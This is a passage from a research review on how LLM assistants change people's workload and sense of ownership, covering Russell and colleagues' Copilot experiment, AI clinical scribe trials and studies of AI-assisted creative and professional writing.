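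Two savings had to be about 2.7 points apart to differ significantly, so the experiment could have missed a gentle slope among the first three tasks. But there is no sign of one in the predicted direction, since the poem, the most subjective of the three, had the biggest saving. A straight line fitted through all four tasks in the predicted order would slope significantly downwards (t of about 3.2) because of the reflection at the end. The reflection differs from the other three tasks, and there is little evidence of a smooth gradient across all four.

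The evidence that the savings on reflection differ from those on the other tasks is weakest for planning. The planning and reflection savings differ by 3.49 points (p = .012), but Russell and colleagues made six such comparisons and appear not to have corrected for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, multiplying by six, would raise the p-value to about .07, although a less strict one would keep it just under .05. The differences between reflection and the poem and between reflection and reading remain clearly significant under either correction.

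The study also used just two prompts for each kind of task. Repeating it with other people but the same prompts would show whether the reflection result holds for favourite films and albums, but not whether it holds for a letter to a grandparent or a personal statement for a job.

### Quality and enjoyment

Copilot raised the reading scores (p < .001), but those scores partly measure Copilot itself, since it could answer the questions easily.

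Three members of the research team graded the plans, poems and reflections from 1 to 5 for breadth and for depth. Only the plans improved with Copilot (p < .001). The graders' consistency, on an index where 1 is perfect, was .82 for the plans, .75 for the reflections and .65 for the poems.

Breadth and depth are sensible standards for a plan with a checklist but odd ones for a poem, which can be narrow and very good. They also favour the detailed output that Copilot produces when a prompt lists what to include. The researchers do not report hiding from the graders which pieces involved Copilot. A grader who knew, or who recognised the style, could have unintentionally marked those pieces up or down.

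People reported a much lighter workload when writing the poem with Copilot, and the graders saw no change in quality. That suits someone who just needs a few acceptable lines. But one participant found it easier and "quite boring", and complained that the result was ordinary and did not represent their own feelings, which the graders were not assessing.

The researchers measured enjoyment as a rating of the overall experience, from terrible to amazing. It rose for reading, the poem and planning, and did not change significantly for the reflection. For planning, the results table shows an increase of 1.35 points (p = .033) and the text also describes an increase, but the caption of the enjoyment graph reports no change. The table is the better guide because it contains the estimate. The increase is still borderline, with an interval from about 0.1 to 2.6.

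### What participants said about Copilot

The written comments were optional, so they cannot show how common an opinion was. They do suggest what the ratings might be made of.

Most participants found Copilot very helpful for the reading questions. One participant would not want to use it for these questions, because they expected to skip checking and then worry about whether the answers were right. A rating given straight after the task may not capture this worry.

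In the planning task, one person valued the tool's ideas as a starting point. Another kept asking for specific information but got generic replies, and after the first draft found the tool "more frustrating than helpful". If several people had the same trouble, it might explain why planning had the smallest of the three reductions in workload. Readers could test this with the separate frustration ratings, but Russell and colleagues report only the combined score.

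Most participants disliked writing poems or had little experience of it, and their time limits were strict, so they welcomed a quick draft. For the reflection, participants found that Copilot could not help them with their own experiences and feelings, though one was glad of a short introduction to the album that would otherwise have taken some research. Many participants complained about the wait for Copilot's replies.

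Without the six separate ratings, it is hard to tell which part of the workload fell. Getting a draft in seconds could reduce time pressure as well as mental demand. Participants may also have rated their own performance as better, which would lower the average. If the scale ran from 0 to 20, that cannot be the whole explanation, because the performance rating could change the average by at most 3.3 points, less than any of the three reductions.

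The paper also does not report what people asked Copilot, how much of its text they kept, or how long they worked. Many people may hardly have used Copilot for the reflection. If so, the lack of a reduction in effort would show that they did not think it worth using, rather than that using it failed to help.

### Brain, heart and skin measures

The researchers also recorded brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the forehead and uses the returning light to estimate changes in blood oxygen. A probe on each side of the forehead covered part of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, reasoning and holding information in mind. A wristband recorded heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, and the electrical activity of the skin, which changes with sweating.

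If Copilot reduced mental work, prefrontal activity might have dropped too. The researchers measured very slow waves in blood oxygen, which weaken when the region becomes more active. Copilot had no significant effect on these waves in either signal from the left forehead probe (p = .113 and .150) or the right one (p = .437 and .683), and its effect did not depend on the task. The wristband measures did not change significantly either, although heart rate came fairly close (p = .074).

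These results are weak evidence that nothing changed. Noisy data, an experimenter's error and one person's refusal to wear the headband left 14 people in the brain analysis. Six people were also missing from the wristband analysis. Russell and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have been too easy to produce a visible difference. They contrast these tasks with the n-back task, in which people see a series of items and say whether each matches the one a set number of steps earlier.

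*Load-Dependent Prefrontal Cortex Activation Assessed by Continuous-Wave Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* gives some support to this idea. Its 19 young adults showed more prefrontal activity when they had to look back two or three steps instead of one. This activity was linked to how well they performed but not to how difficult they found the task. The brain signal and the ratings may not change together even when difficulty clearly changes, so a flat signal in the Copilot experiment does not show that people were wrong about their workload.

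The brain recordings differed between tasks, whether or not people had Copilot. Brain activity recorded at the right side of the forehead was higher during personal reflection than during planning (p = .036) or reading (p = .042). The researchers attributed this to episodic memory, since people were reflecting on their own past.

The result is fragile. The overall test of task differences only just met the significance threshold (p = .024 against .025). The other signal from the same probe did not differ significantly between tasks (p = .898), nor did the left side. The reflection also did not differ significantly from the poem (p = .142), although the memory explanation depends most on a difference between these two tasks.

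### Is episodic memory the reason?

Russell and colleagues conclude from these results that assistants become less helpful as a task draws more on episodic memory. More tentatively, they link this decline to the default mode network, a set of brain regions associated with thinking about oneself and recalling one's past.

Some evidence supports the first conclusion. Before the experiment, the researchers correctly predicted that the reflection would be the task where Copilot struggled, and the participants' comments are consistent with this. But the researchers had also expected the poem to engage episodic memory more than reading or planning did. They described the poem as a "purely creative" task, in contrast to one that depends on memory, only after it showed the largest saving.

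Other research makes that contrast hard to maintain. *The Neuroscience Behind Writing* summarises a 2013 brain-imaging study of 28 people with no experience of creative writing, which linked the writing task to episodic memory, among other processes. According to *Mapping the artistic brain*, professional writers show more activity than beginners in the default network and in regions involved in memory retrieval. If such activity marks the point where assistants stop helping, experienced poets should benefit less from Copilot than novices do. But experienced poets should also benefit less because they need less help, so this result would not show which explanation is right.

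The brain evidence adds little, because the researchers interpreted prefrontal activity in two ways. They treated it as a measure of mental workload when they compared Copilot with no Copilot, but as a sign of memory when they compared the reflection with the other tasks. The higher activity during the reflection could equally mean that it was harder, or that people were more emotionally involved in it.

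Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025), in *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, call this problem reverse inference. A task may reliably activate a brain region, but many other tasks activate it too, so activity there does not show what a person is doing mentally. They advise researchers to compare conditions that match as closely as possible. A reflection on an album and a multiple-choice reading test differ in the amount of typing, emotion and freedom to choose what to say, as well as in their use of memory.

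The probes were also poorly placed to detect memory of one's own life. They were on the forehead because Russell's dissertation, *Beyond Workload* (2025), is about computer interfaces that respond to signals from the prefrontal cortex. Donarelli, Civilotti and colleagues (2025), in *Autobiographical Memory*, compared meta-analyses of brain scans and found that the areas most strongly associated with recalling personal events include the posterior cingulate cortex, the hippocampus and the precuneus. These are far back or deep in the brain, and fNIRS cannot measure activity more than about two centimetres down, as Jones and colleagues point out. The medial prefrontal cortex is also one of the associated areas, but it lies along the midline, between the two probes.

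The side of the brain involved also raises doubts about the memory explanation. Russell and colleagues cite studies from the 1990s that connected the right prefrontal cortex with retrieving episodic memories, but later work on how people remember their own pasts points more to the left side. *Autobiographical Memory Disturbances in Depression* summarises Svoboda and others' 2006 analysis of 24 studies, which found a mainly left-sided network. In the experiment in *Shared and differential default-mode related patterns of activity*, the right frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, was less active when people recalled their own past than when they did the control task. These findings don't refute the memory explanation, because the field is too unsettled. Of the 50 brain areas that Donarelli and colleagues collected from nine meta-analyses, 28 appeared in only one.

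There is also doubt about the signal itself. According to *Optical imaging and spectroscopy for the study of the human brain*, the origin of slow waves like these is still unclear, and at least some of them come from blood flow throughout the body.

The researchers infer from the averages of four tasks that recalling one's own past makes Copilot less useful, but those tasks differ in many other ways. They could have tested this more directly by checking whether people with more of the relevant brain activity during a task got less relief from Copilot on that task. They do not report such a comparison.

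### Simpler explanations

Copilot may have failed to help with the reflection because only the participants had the necessary information. To get a useful paragraph, they would have had to type out the memory, which is most of the work of writing the reflection. This explanation still relies on the role of personal memory but does not assume any particular brain state. The same difficulty would arise with a report on a meeting that had no notes.

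Truth may matter as well, because the reflection task asked for real experiences. Copilot could easily have invented a childhood memory, but a participant who followed the instructions could not have used it. A poem about joy, however, can describe a moment that never happened, and one of the prompts asked people to imagine one.

Alternatively, the reflection task may have been easy to begin with. Most people can talk about their favourite film without much preparation, whereas many of these participants rarely wrote poems. An assistant can save less effort on a task that already feels easy, and any saving might be offset by the work of writing requests and waiting for replies. The researchers plot the unaided score for each task but do not tabulate it or test whether Copilot saved more effort on tasks that were more demanding without it. The reflection task was not trivial, though, because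 the prompt asked for as much detail as possible, including quotes and scenes.

Russell and colleagues favour inexperience as the explanation for the poem result, and they warn against extending that result to skilled writers. They also suspect that people approached the poem with less rigour than the other tasks. Someone who doesn't care much about a poem will accept the first draft, which takes very little effort. Payment was fixed, so it gave participants no reason to do more.

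Further experiments could test these explanations against each other. In one, participants would write brief notes about their memories, then turn them into a reflection with or without Copilot. If missing information was the obstacle, Copilot should now reduce their effort, even though the task is still about their own lives. If the obstacle is recalling the past, Copilot should help much less. A second experiment could ask half the participants to invent a favourite film and some memories to go with it. A large reduction in effort for that group would suggest that Copilot's benefit depends on whether the text has to be true. Recruiting experienced poets as well as novices would show how much of the reduction on the poem came from inexperience.

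### How far the results extend

The participants were young, and the planning prompts were evidently written for students, since they mention fields of study and undecided majors. Older workers who plan events for a living might find Copilot's suggestions less useful, or might be better at telling it what they need. The sample was also small, and its exact size is slightly unclear because the reported statistics fit 20 people for workload and 21 for quality.

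Participants necessarily knew when they had Copilot. Someone who has just been taught what a tool can do may expect the work to feel easier and rate it accordingly. Expectation alone would not easily explain why the ratings fell for three tasks but not the fourth, unless people also expected Copilot to be useless for personal writing. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes Copilot, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

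The GPT-4 model used in the experiment is several generations behind current ones, and Copilot now works differently in Word. It edits documents by default, where it used to make suggestions, according to a guide from the engineering firm Arup (2026). Faster replies and better searching could remove some of the irritation that people described, especially in planning. The effect on personal reflection is harder to predict. A better model still could not supply someone's reasons for caring about an album, but it might ask better questions, and answering them would take a different kind of work.

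## Reading, planning and clinical notes: effort in structured tasks

In Russell and colleagues' experiment, Copilot reduced workload on both structured tasks, the reading questions and the event plan. In other research on similar tasks, and in hospitals' much larger-scale research on clinical notes, people usually rate the work as lighter with an assistant, but how much lighter is uncertain. For clinical notes, workload fell by about 9 points out of 100 in the largest randomised trial, but by 24 to 40 points in studies that surveyed clinicians before and after they got the tool.

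### What the assistant takes over

An assistant can do four jobs in a structured task: finding information, keeping track of it, writing, and formatting the result.

| Job | Reading test | Event plan | Clinical note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Locating the relevant lines | Looking up venues and speakers | Picking out symptoms and decisions from a conversation |
| Holding it in mind | Comparing several lines with four possible answers | Tracking the date, budget and list of requirements | Remembering what the patient said until there is time to write |
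| Composing | Almost none | Writing the agenda and descriptions | Writing the history, findings and treatment plan |
| Formatting | None | Laying out a schedule | Sorting everything under standard headings |

The effort saved should depend on how much of the task consists of these jobs. A multiple-choice test involves almost no writing, so an assistant can save much effort only by doing the reading and reasoning. By the end of a visit, a doctor has done much of the medical thinking but still has to write a page of notes, which an assistant could draft. In every case, the person remains responsible for whether the result is right.

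### Reading and test questions

Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, randomly assigned 60 adults to use either a chatbot or ordinary web search, and analysed data from 56. Each person wrote 75 to 100 words on each of 12 questions, such as what environmental challenges sea turtles face. The chatbot group used Phi-3, a small language model, and could check its answers on the web. The other group used Google with its AI summaries switched off.

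| Average | Web search | Chatbot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, rated after each question (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Mental demand, rated at the end (out of 10) | 5.7 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Effort, rated at the end (out of 10) | 4.2 | 3.5 | No |
| Temporal demand, rated at the end (out of 10) | 5.4 | 4.6 | No |
| Seconds per question | 242 | 208 | No |
| Answer accuracy | 53% | 54% | No |
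| Websites consulted per question | 1.5 | 0.6 | Yes |

The significant drops in effort and mental demand ratings were both roughly 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The evidence is stronger for the drop in effort, because a second statistical analysis only weakly supported the drop in mental demand. People rated their effort after each of the 12 questions and once at the end, but only the ratings after each question differed clearly. This may be because an average of 12 fresh ratings is less noisy than a single rating at the end.

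Comparing the chatbot with web search probably makes the effort it saved look small. Google had already made information easy to find, and the web group copied and pasted about half of its answers without changing them. The chatbot mainly removed the work of choosing between websites and combining their information. Marois and colleagues left the frustration ratings out of their analysis, so the results do not show whether the chatbot was more frustrating to use.

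Copying also worked well on these questions, because a list of correct facts earned full marks. Marois and colleagues cite an experiment by Stadler and others in which people weighed conflicting claims about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Those who used ChatGPT reported less mental workload than those who used Google, but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations.

TreeReader, a tool for reading academic papers, takes over less of the work. It shows a paper as a tree of short summaries written by a language model, and readers can open the original text of any section. In *TreeReader*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had five computer science researchers read one review article with the tool and another in a PDF reader. Participants skimmed each article for five minutes, then spent up to 25 minutes answering eight questions about it. Average workload ratings were lower with TreeReader,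 but participants did not rate their own performance higher, and some had trouble finding specific details.

With five people rating on a five-point scale, one person changing a rating by one step shifts the group average by 5 points out of 100. The researchers alternated the order of the tools, but five people cannot be split evenly between two orders. They also excluded text search, which most people would use to find something in a PDF. The study is a reasonable first look at a new tool, but it has too few ratings to show how much effort summaries save.

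*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an AI assistant, one of which adapted its replies to the user's expertise. That version gave novices plain explanations with examples and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short technical answers. Sixteen users of a business data platform were given ten minutes for each of two sets of eight certification questions. The analysis covered 13 of them, because three experts never consulted the assistant. Since the study compared only the two versions, its results cannot show how much effort either saved over working alone.

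The 13 participants' average effort rating fell from 4.53 with the standard version to 4.38 with the personalised one. Mental demand rose from 5.00 to 5.31 and frustration from 3.69 to 3.84. The average of all six ratings fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.04. If people answered in whole numbers, the drop in effort amounts to a total of two points across the group. These figures describe what this group reported and don't support any wider conclusion.

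Effort and mental demand ratings usually move together, but here effort was lower and mental demand was higher. The way people reached their answers may explain this. Excluding questions they already knew, they said the standard version gave them the answer directly 47% of the time, compared with 23% for the personalised one. They worked the answer out from the reply 18% of the time with the standard version and 35% with the personalised one. The researchers put more weight on the personalised replies being slow and, for novices, long. When four novices later compared replies without a time limit, they preferred the personalised ones in about four out of five comparisons. The test's ten-minute limit may therefore have made otherwise welcome explanations a burden.

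### Planning

A planner has more requirements to keep track of than someone answering a reading question, and an assistant may not know all of them. In *Intelligent-TBLT for EFL Learners' Reading and Writing Skills*, Çelik (2025) gave 15 pupils in Türkiye a planning problem. In small groups, they had to choose up to 10 kilograms of equipment for two months on a desert island, follow rules written in difficult English, and describe their plan in 180 to 220 words. They could use ChatGPT to understand the rules and gather ideas, but not to write the final plan.

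The pupils' NASA-TLX ratings averaged 11.9 on a 21-point scale. Pupils filled in the form after five minutes, before Çelik allowed them to use ChatGPT, and every group later had access to it. The ratings therefore measure how heavy the task felt while pupils were struggling with the rules and can't be used to judge ChatGPT's effect.

The pupils' written comments are more relevant. They said that ChatGPT explained hard words and calmed them down, and one wrote that it "made it feel easier, so we spent more time thinking". For that pupil, effort seems to have moved from vocabulary to the plan. But one of the questions was whether ChatGPT had made the task feel easier, which invited such answers. Çelik could have tested whether it did by having half the groups finish without ChatGPT and giving everyone the form at the end. Without this comparison, the study cannot confirm the saving that Copilot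 users reported when they planned an event.

### How an AI scribe drafts a clinical note

Doctors have to write a note after almost every visit, and many finish their notes in the evening. An ambient AI scribe records the visit and drafts the note from the recording, so the doctor doesn't have to type a request.

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, describe how clinicians use Abridge, one of the main AI scribes. The clinician selects the appointment in the medical record system, asks the patient for consent and starts recording. The software then drafts a medical note in the standard format. The clinician reads and edits the draft, and can highlight a passage to see the matching part of the transcript or hear the recording. The edited note then goes into the patient's record.

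The scribe therefore does all four jobs in the table, including selecting what goes in the note, which makes it both more useful and riskier than dictation software. A 2026 review, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, warns that a scribe can omit details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up.

### What the randomised trials found

In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 participants. Thirteen of the studies were about scribes. They report that scribes consistently lowered NASA-TLX scores by 24 to 40 points, but that range mixes scales. The 40 comes from a trial that used four questions with a combined maximum of 400, so it equals 10 points out of 100.

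In that trial, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of three groups. For two months, one group used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another used a scribe called Nabla, and the third carried on as usual. Task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and by 31.7 with Nabla. For both scribes together the reduction was 35.8 points, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 63.7. In points out of 100:

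35.8 ÷ 4 = 9.0, with an interval from 2 to 16

The four questions probably include physical demand, since Olson and colleagues describe a four-question version for physicians that leaves out performance and frustration. If scribes did not change physical demand, the other three ratings fell by an average of about 12 points, which is worthwhile but well short of 40. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the trial covered 72,000 visits, but all were at one academic medical centre and over a short period.

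Afshar's team at the University of Wisconsin gave an AI scribe to everyone in their trial, in random order. The 66 clinicians started in three waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Those still waiting were compared with those who had started, so a busy or quiet month affected both groups. The main outcome, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people, fell by 0.44 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62). UW Health reports that task load also improved. Consultant360, a medical news site, adds that professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, state that the scribe's maker provided no funding.

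A smaller randomised study found a much bigger effect on workload. According to a review by Gong and colleagues, Hudson and others had 40 clinicians work both with and without a scribe, and their total workload score fell from 221 to 118 with it. The review gives this drop as 46.6% in one place and 60.7% in another, but only the lower figure matches the totals. The study used three questions, so if each was scored out of 100, the average fell by about 34 points. The within-subjects design makes the ratings more sensitive, but the follow-up lasted only two weeks, when the tool was still new.

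### What the before-and-after studies found

In most scribe studies, researchers survey clinicians before and after giving them the tool, with no comparison group. Olson and colleagues did this with 263 clinicians in six American health systems. After 30 days, the average for three questions about writing notes had fallen from 7.10 to 4.46 on a 10-point scale, a drop of 26 points out of 100 if the scale started at 0, or 29 if it started at 1. Gong and colleagues also include a study by Shah and others, in which scores among 48 physicians fell by 24 points.

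*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii for three months. On a scale from 0 to 20, mental demand fell from 12.3 to 6.6, time pressure from 14.6 to 6.1 and effort from 14.1 to 7.9.

The largest drop in this group comes from 14 emergency departments in Virginia. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) found that the average workload score fell 40.2 points, from 72.1 before the AI scribe was introduced to 31.9 eight weeks afterwards. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 answered the second, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 in the second group used the scribe, but they made up only about one in eleven of the 166 clinicians who used it during the study. The hospitals also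 introduced a new note template at the same time, which could have made the work easier by itself.

| Study | Comparison | Clinicians | Fall in workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Random groups, with or without a scribe | 238 | About 9 |
| Hudson and others | Same people with and without, random order | 40 | About 34 |
| Shah and others | Before and after | 48 | 24 |
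| Olson and colleagues | Before and after | 263 | 26 to 29 |
| Harvey and colleagues | Before and after | 79 | 34 |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Before and after, mostly different people | 25, then 15 | 40 |

The rows use different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 9 and the rest is harder to dismiss. A comparison group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, whether because of a quieter season, a new template, or volunteers signing up when their paperwork was at its worst. Hudson's result shows that the lack of a comparison group cannot fully explain the gap. The trial by Lukac and colleagues deserves the most weight because it is large and randomised, but it is one trial in one place.

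Gong and colleagues include a simulation by Nawaz and others with implausibly good results. Eight psychiatrists rated their total workload at 461.3 without a scribe and 25.0 with one. If the total is the sum of six ratings out of 100, the average rating with the scribe was 4.2. That is lower than any score Grier collected, including those from people who were only waiting.

For their main estimates, Gong and colleagues pooled workload ratings from only two studies, both before-and-after. Effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations (interval 0.42 to 2.16) and time pressure by 1.46 (0.11 to 2.81). Mental demand also fell by 1.29, but the interval ran from a fall of 3.64 to a rise of 1.07. Two studies give almost no information about how much results vary between hospitals, and correcting for this made the intervals about 6.5 times wider than a conventional method would have. In the text, Gong and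 colleagues rate the certainty that scribes reduce workload as moderate. In their summary table, which is the better guide, they rate it as very low for mental demand, low for time pressure and moderate for effort.

### Expectancy effects

Clinicians know whether they have a scribe, so they may report an improvement because they expect one. This expectancy effect is as hard to rule out here as in the Copilot experiment. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but physicians who received a scribe could still hope that it would help, and those who did not could feel let down.

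The surveys sometimes encouraged such expectations. In the study by Olson and colleagues, the follow-up questions began "With Abridge", and Abridge sent out the surveys in five of the six health systems. The answers were not anonymous. The researchers who analysed them were independent of the company, but this could not remove any bias already in the answers.

People who like a tool are also more likely to keep using it and to answer questions about it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 70% of 141 current users said a scribe reduced their cognitive workload during consultations, 28% saw no change and 2% reported an increase. These figures exclude any doctors who found the scribe tiring and stopped using it. Similarly, 40% of participants in the study by Olson and colleagues did not complete both surveys.

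Workload ratings have improved even where clinicians used a tool sparingly. Gong and colleagues describe a study by Garcia and others in which GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages for 162 physicians. The physicians' task load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 in five weeks, although the review reports only 20% adoption. In the emergency departments, the typical user relied on the scribe for 16% of their notes. It is hard to see how help with about a fifth of the work could reduce the overall load so much, unless the tools helped with the most tedious messages and notes or the survey respondents used them more than their colleagues did.

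### Ratings and measured minutes

Medical record systems log how long clinicians spend on notes, which provides an objective check on the ratings. The savings in the logs are smaller and less consistent than those in the ratings.

Harvey and colleagues examined the logs of the 45 clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. Their time on notes fell from 66.2 to 52.6 minutes a day. Their time in the record system outside working hours fell by 3.6 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. Yet in the survey, the number of clinicians who reported spending eight or more hours a week on this work outside clinic hours dropped from 25 to 6. The survey covered all 79 clinicians and the logs only the heavy users, so the two are not directly comparable, but the mismatch is more striking because heavy users should have saved the most time.

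A larger study by Rotenstein and others, summarised in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, found a similar saving. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. The researchers compared the change in documentation time among adopters with the change among everyone else, and estimated that scribes saved 16.0 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments (interval 13.7 to 18.3). UW Health reports a larger saving of 30 minutes a day in the Wisconsin trial.

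In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, time on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and did not change significantly with DAX Copilot. Physicians using DAX Copilot nevertheless reported at least as much relief as those using Nabla. Comments in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, a study of DAX Copilot, range from a report of saving 15 minutes a day to a complaint that the tool was "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

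Expectancy could explain the difference between ratings and minutes, but a scribe could also make the same minutes easier. Without one, a doctor has to listen to a patient while typing or trying to remember what to type later. Listening and writing both use language, so in Wickens's model they interfere with each other. A scribe removes much of that conflict even if the doctor spends just as long on the note afterwards. Clinicians in the study by Olson and colleagues said they could give patients more of their attention, and their average rating for this rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10.

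Patients' ratings of how well clinicians listened show mixed results. In the emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top rating for whether the doctor took time to listen when the doctor used the scribe, compared with 76.6% when the doctor did not. In Hawaii, the share of heavy users' patients who said their clinician had listened carefully hardly changed, from 92.6% to 93.2%, though it had little room to rise.

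### Reviewing drafts as well as writing less

A clinician who uses an AI scribe edits and signs a draft instead of writing the note. Writing from memory requires recalling what happened and finding words for it, while reviewing requires comparing fluent text with that memory and noticing what is wrong or missing. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page points to them.

In the emergency department data, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe. But when Kashiouris and colleagues compared notes by the same people, the clinicians took about as long to correct the scribe's draft as to revise their own, with a median difference in active editing time of 0.17 minutes (95% interval −1.00 to 1.55). The researchers timed editing only after a first draft existed, so the figure excludes time spent typing or dictating that draft. The scribe may have saved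 time at that stage.

Many drafts need little correction. In Hawaii, clinicians assessed 494 notes and reported changing less than a quarter of the text in 84% of them, including 21% that they did not change at all. They rated 87% as accurate or extremely accurate. The same clinicians were responsible for finding the mistakes, so a note with an error they missed would count as accurate. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

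It is not known whether reviewing is tiring enough to cancel out much of the saving. Gong and colleagues call this effort "verification burden" and acknowledge that none of the 21 studies measured it with a validated instrument. The usual survey questions may miss it. For example, Olson and colleagues asked clinicians how mentally demanding it was to write their notes, so the answers may leave out the effort of reading them. Kashiouris and colleagues recommend that future studies measure writing, editing and vigilance separately.

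### When AI adds a task

One AI system in the review raised workload rather than lowering it. Kandaswamy and others studied 40 clinicians and nurses in a children's emergency department that introduced software to warn staff about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Average NASA-TLX scores rose from 43 to 57.

The software predicts a risk and raises an alert. It is not an LLM assistant, and it does not take over any of the staff's writing. Each alert gives them another thing to assess, often while they are busy with another patient. The increase is therefore weak evidence about the effects of scribes or chatbots, though an assistant that interrupted people with unrequested suggestions might cause a similar increase.

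Other decision tools that staff consulted for a particular problem reduced workload. In a simulation by Richardson and others, paediatricians rated mental demand at 6.3 with an electronic guide and 11.8 without it. Sanderson and others found that workload scores were 57.1 with a tool for managing major blood transfusions and 64.5 with paper instructions. In a German study by Wenderott and others of software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans, average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but radiologists' workload ratings did not change significantly.

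## Creative writing and writing about one's own life

In experiments on creative and professional writing, people reported less work when an LLM assistant supplied sentences, but little overall change when it only supplied ideas. They also felt less ownership of the result. A short story writer can judge a draft only by whether it is good and whether it is the story they wanted to tell. A memoirist can also check a draft against what happened, though much of the record exists only in their memory. Researchers have rarely measured workload in writing about one's own life, so nobody can say with confidence how much effort an assistant saves there.

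### Which steps an assistant can take over

*Script&Shift* (Siddiqui, Pea and Subramonyam, 2025) describes three phases of writing: planning, translating ideas into sentences, and reviewing. Writers move back and forth between them. With an assistant, it helps to split reviewing into choosing and revising, because a chatbot can produce ten revisions in seconds but can't predict which one the writer will like.

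| Step | Short story | Account of one's own past |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | The assistant can suggest plots, characters and endings | It can ask questions, but the writer has to remember |
| Drafting | It can write the whole story | It can write up what the writer has told it |
| Choosing | It can recommend a version, but the standard is the writer's taste | Only the writer knows which events mattered |
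| Revising | It can change the length, style or tone | It can reorder and polish, but the writer has to check that the account is still true |

Someone who is happy with the first draft of a story can skip most of the choosing and revising, as many people may have done with the poem in Russell and colleagues' experiment.

Writers can also do most of the drafting themselves. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) cites data from 1,445 sessions with CoAuthor, a tool that offered continuations written by GPT-3. Writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they asked for but still wrote 72.6% of the final text.

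### Ownership falls along with workload

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) measured workload and psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. Their 176 participants each wrote three professional texts of at least 200 words. They wrote an email about a business partnership without an assistant, a project proposal with a button labelled "Ask AI", and a cover letter with a button labelled "Ask Emma". Emma was the same kind of assistant, presented as a style and tone coach. Pressing either button displayed one sentence in grey, written by GPT-4o, which the writer could accept or ignore.

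Although these tasks were not literary, a cover letter has no correct answer and is supposed to sound like the person who signs it. After each text, people completed the Raw TLX and answered four questions about ownership, responsibility, personal connection, and emotional connection. All ratings below are on 7-point scales.

| | Proposal with AI, compared with email | Cover letter with AI, compared with email | Suggestions matched to the writer's style, compared with unmatched |
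|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Psychological ownership | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Quality | −0.28 | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Share of text from the assistant | +31 percentage points | +28 percentage points | +5 percentage points |

On a 0-to-100 scale, people's workload fell by about 15 points and their sense of ownership fell by 14 to 17. They spent about as long on the texts as on the email but made fewer edits, so the work was probably easier but no quicker.

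The main weakness is that participants wrote the email only without the assistant and the cover letter only with it. The partnership email may have been the hardest of the three to write, in which case some of the 15 points have nothing to do with AI. The ownership ratings could be biased in the opposite direction. People would normally feel more attached to a letter about themselves than to an email about a software partnership, so the comparison may understate how much the assistant reduced their sense of ownership.

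Zhang and colleagues randomly chose half the participants to provide a sample of their own writing. GPT-4o extracted five features from it, such as formality and sentence structure, and the assistant imitated them. These participants felt more ownership than the others even though they used more of the assistant's text, and their workload was no different. The gain in ownership was about half the size of the loss that came with using the assistant. Expectation could explain some of the gain, since people who had just provided a writing sample had reason to think the suggestions would sound like them.

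How people give instructions to an assistant also affects the workload. In *PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025), 18 people wrote emails and short stories with an ordinary chatbot and with a canvas of adjustable controls, for example for a story's ending or its characters' names. Both used the same model, but people reported lower mental demand and frustration with the canvas. In *TreeWriter* (2026), people compared Google Docs with an AI tool for planning and writing long documents. They preferred the AI tool on most measures, but the differences in mental demand and frustration were less pronounced. The workload form asked about the tool in general, not the story they had just written, so the answers partly reflect their opinion of the tool.

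### Does effort create ownership?

If people feel a text is theirs because they worked on it, making them work harder should restore the feeling. Joshi and Vogel tested this in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024). They asked 31 people for stories of 150 to 200 words, each based on a different set of three nouns. Each person wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 write three others from prompts of different lengths. The averages below are on 7-point scales.

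| What the person wrote | Ownership | Mental demand | Effort | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
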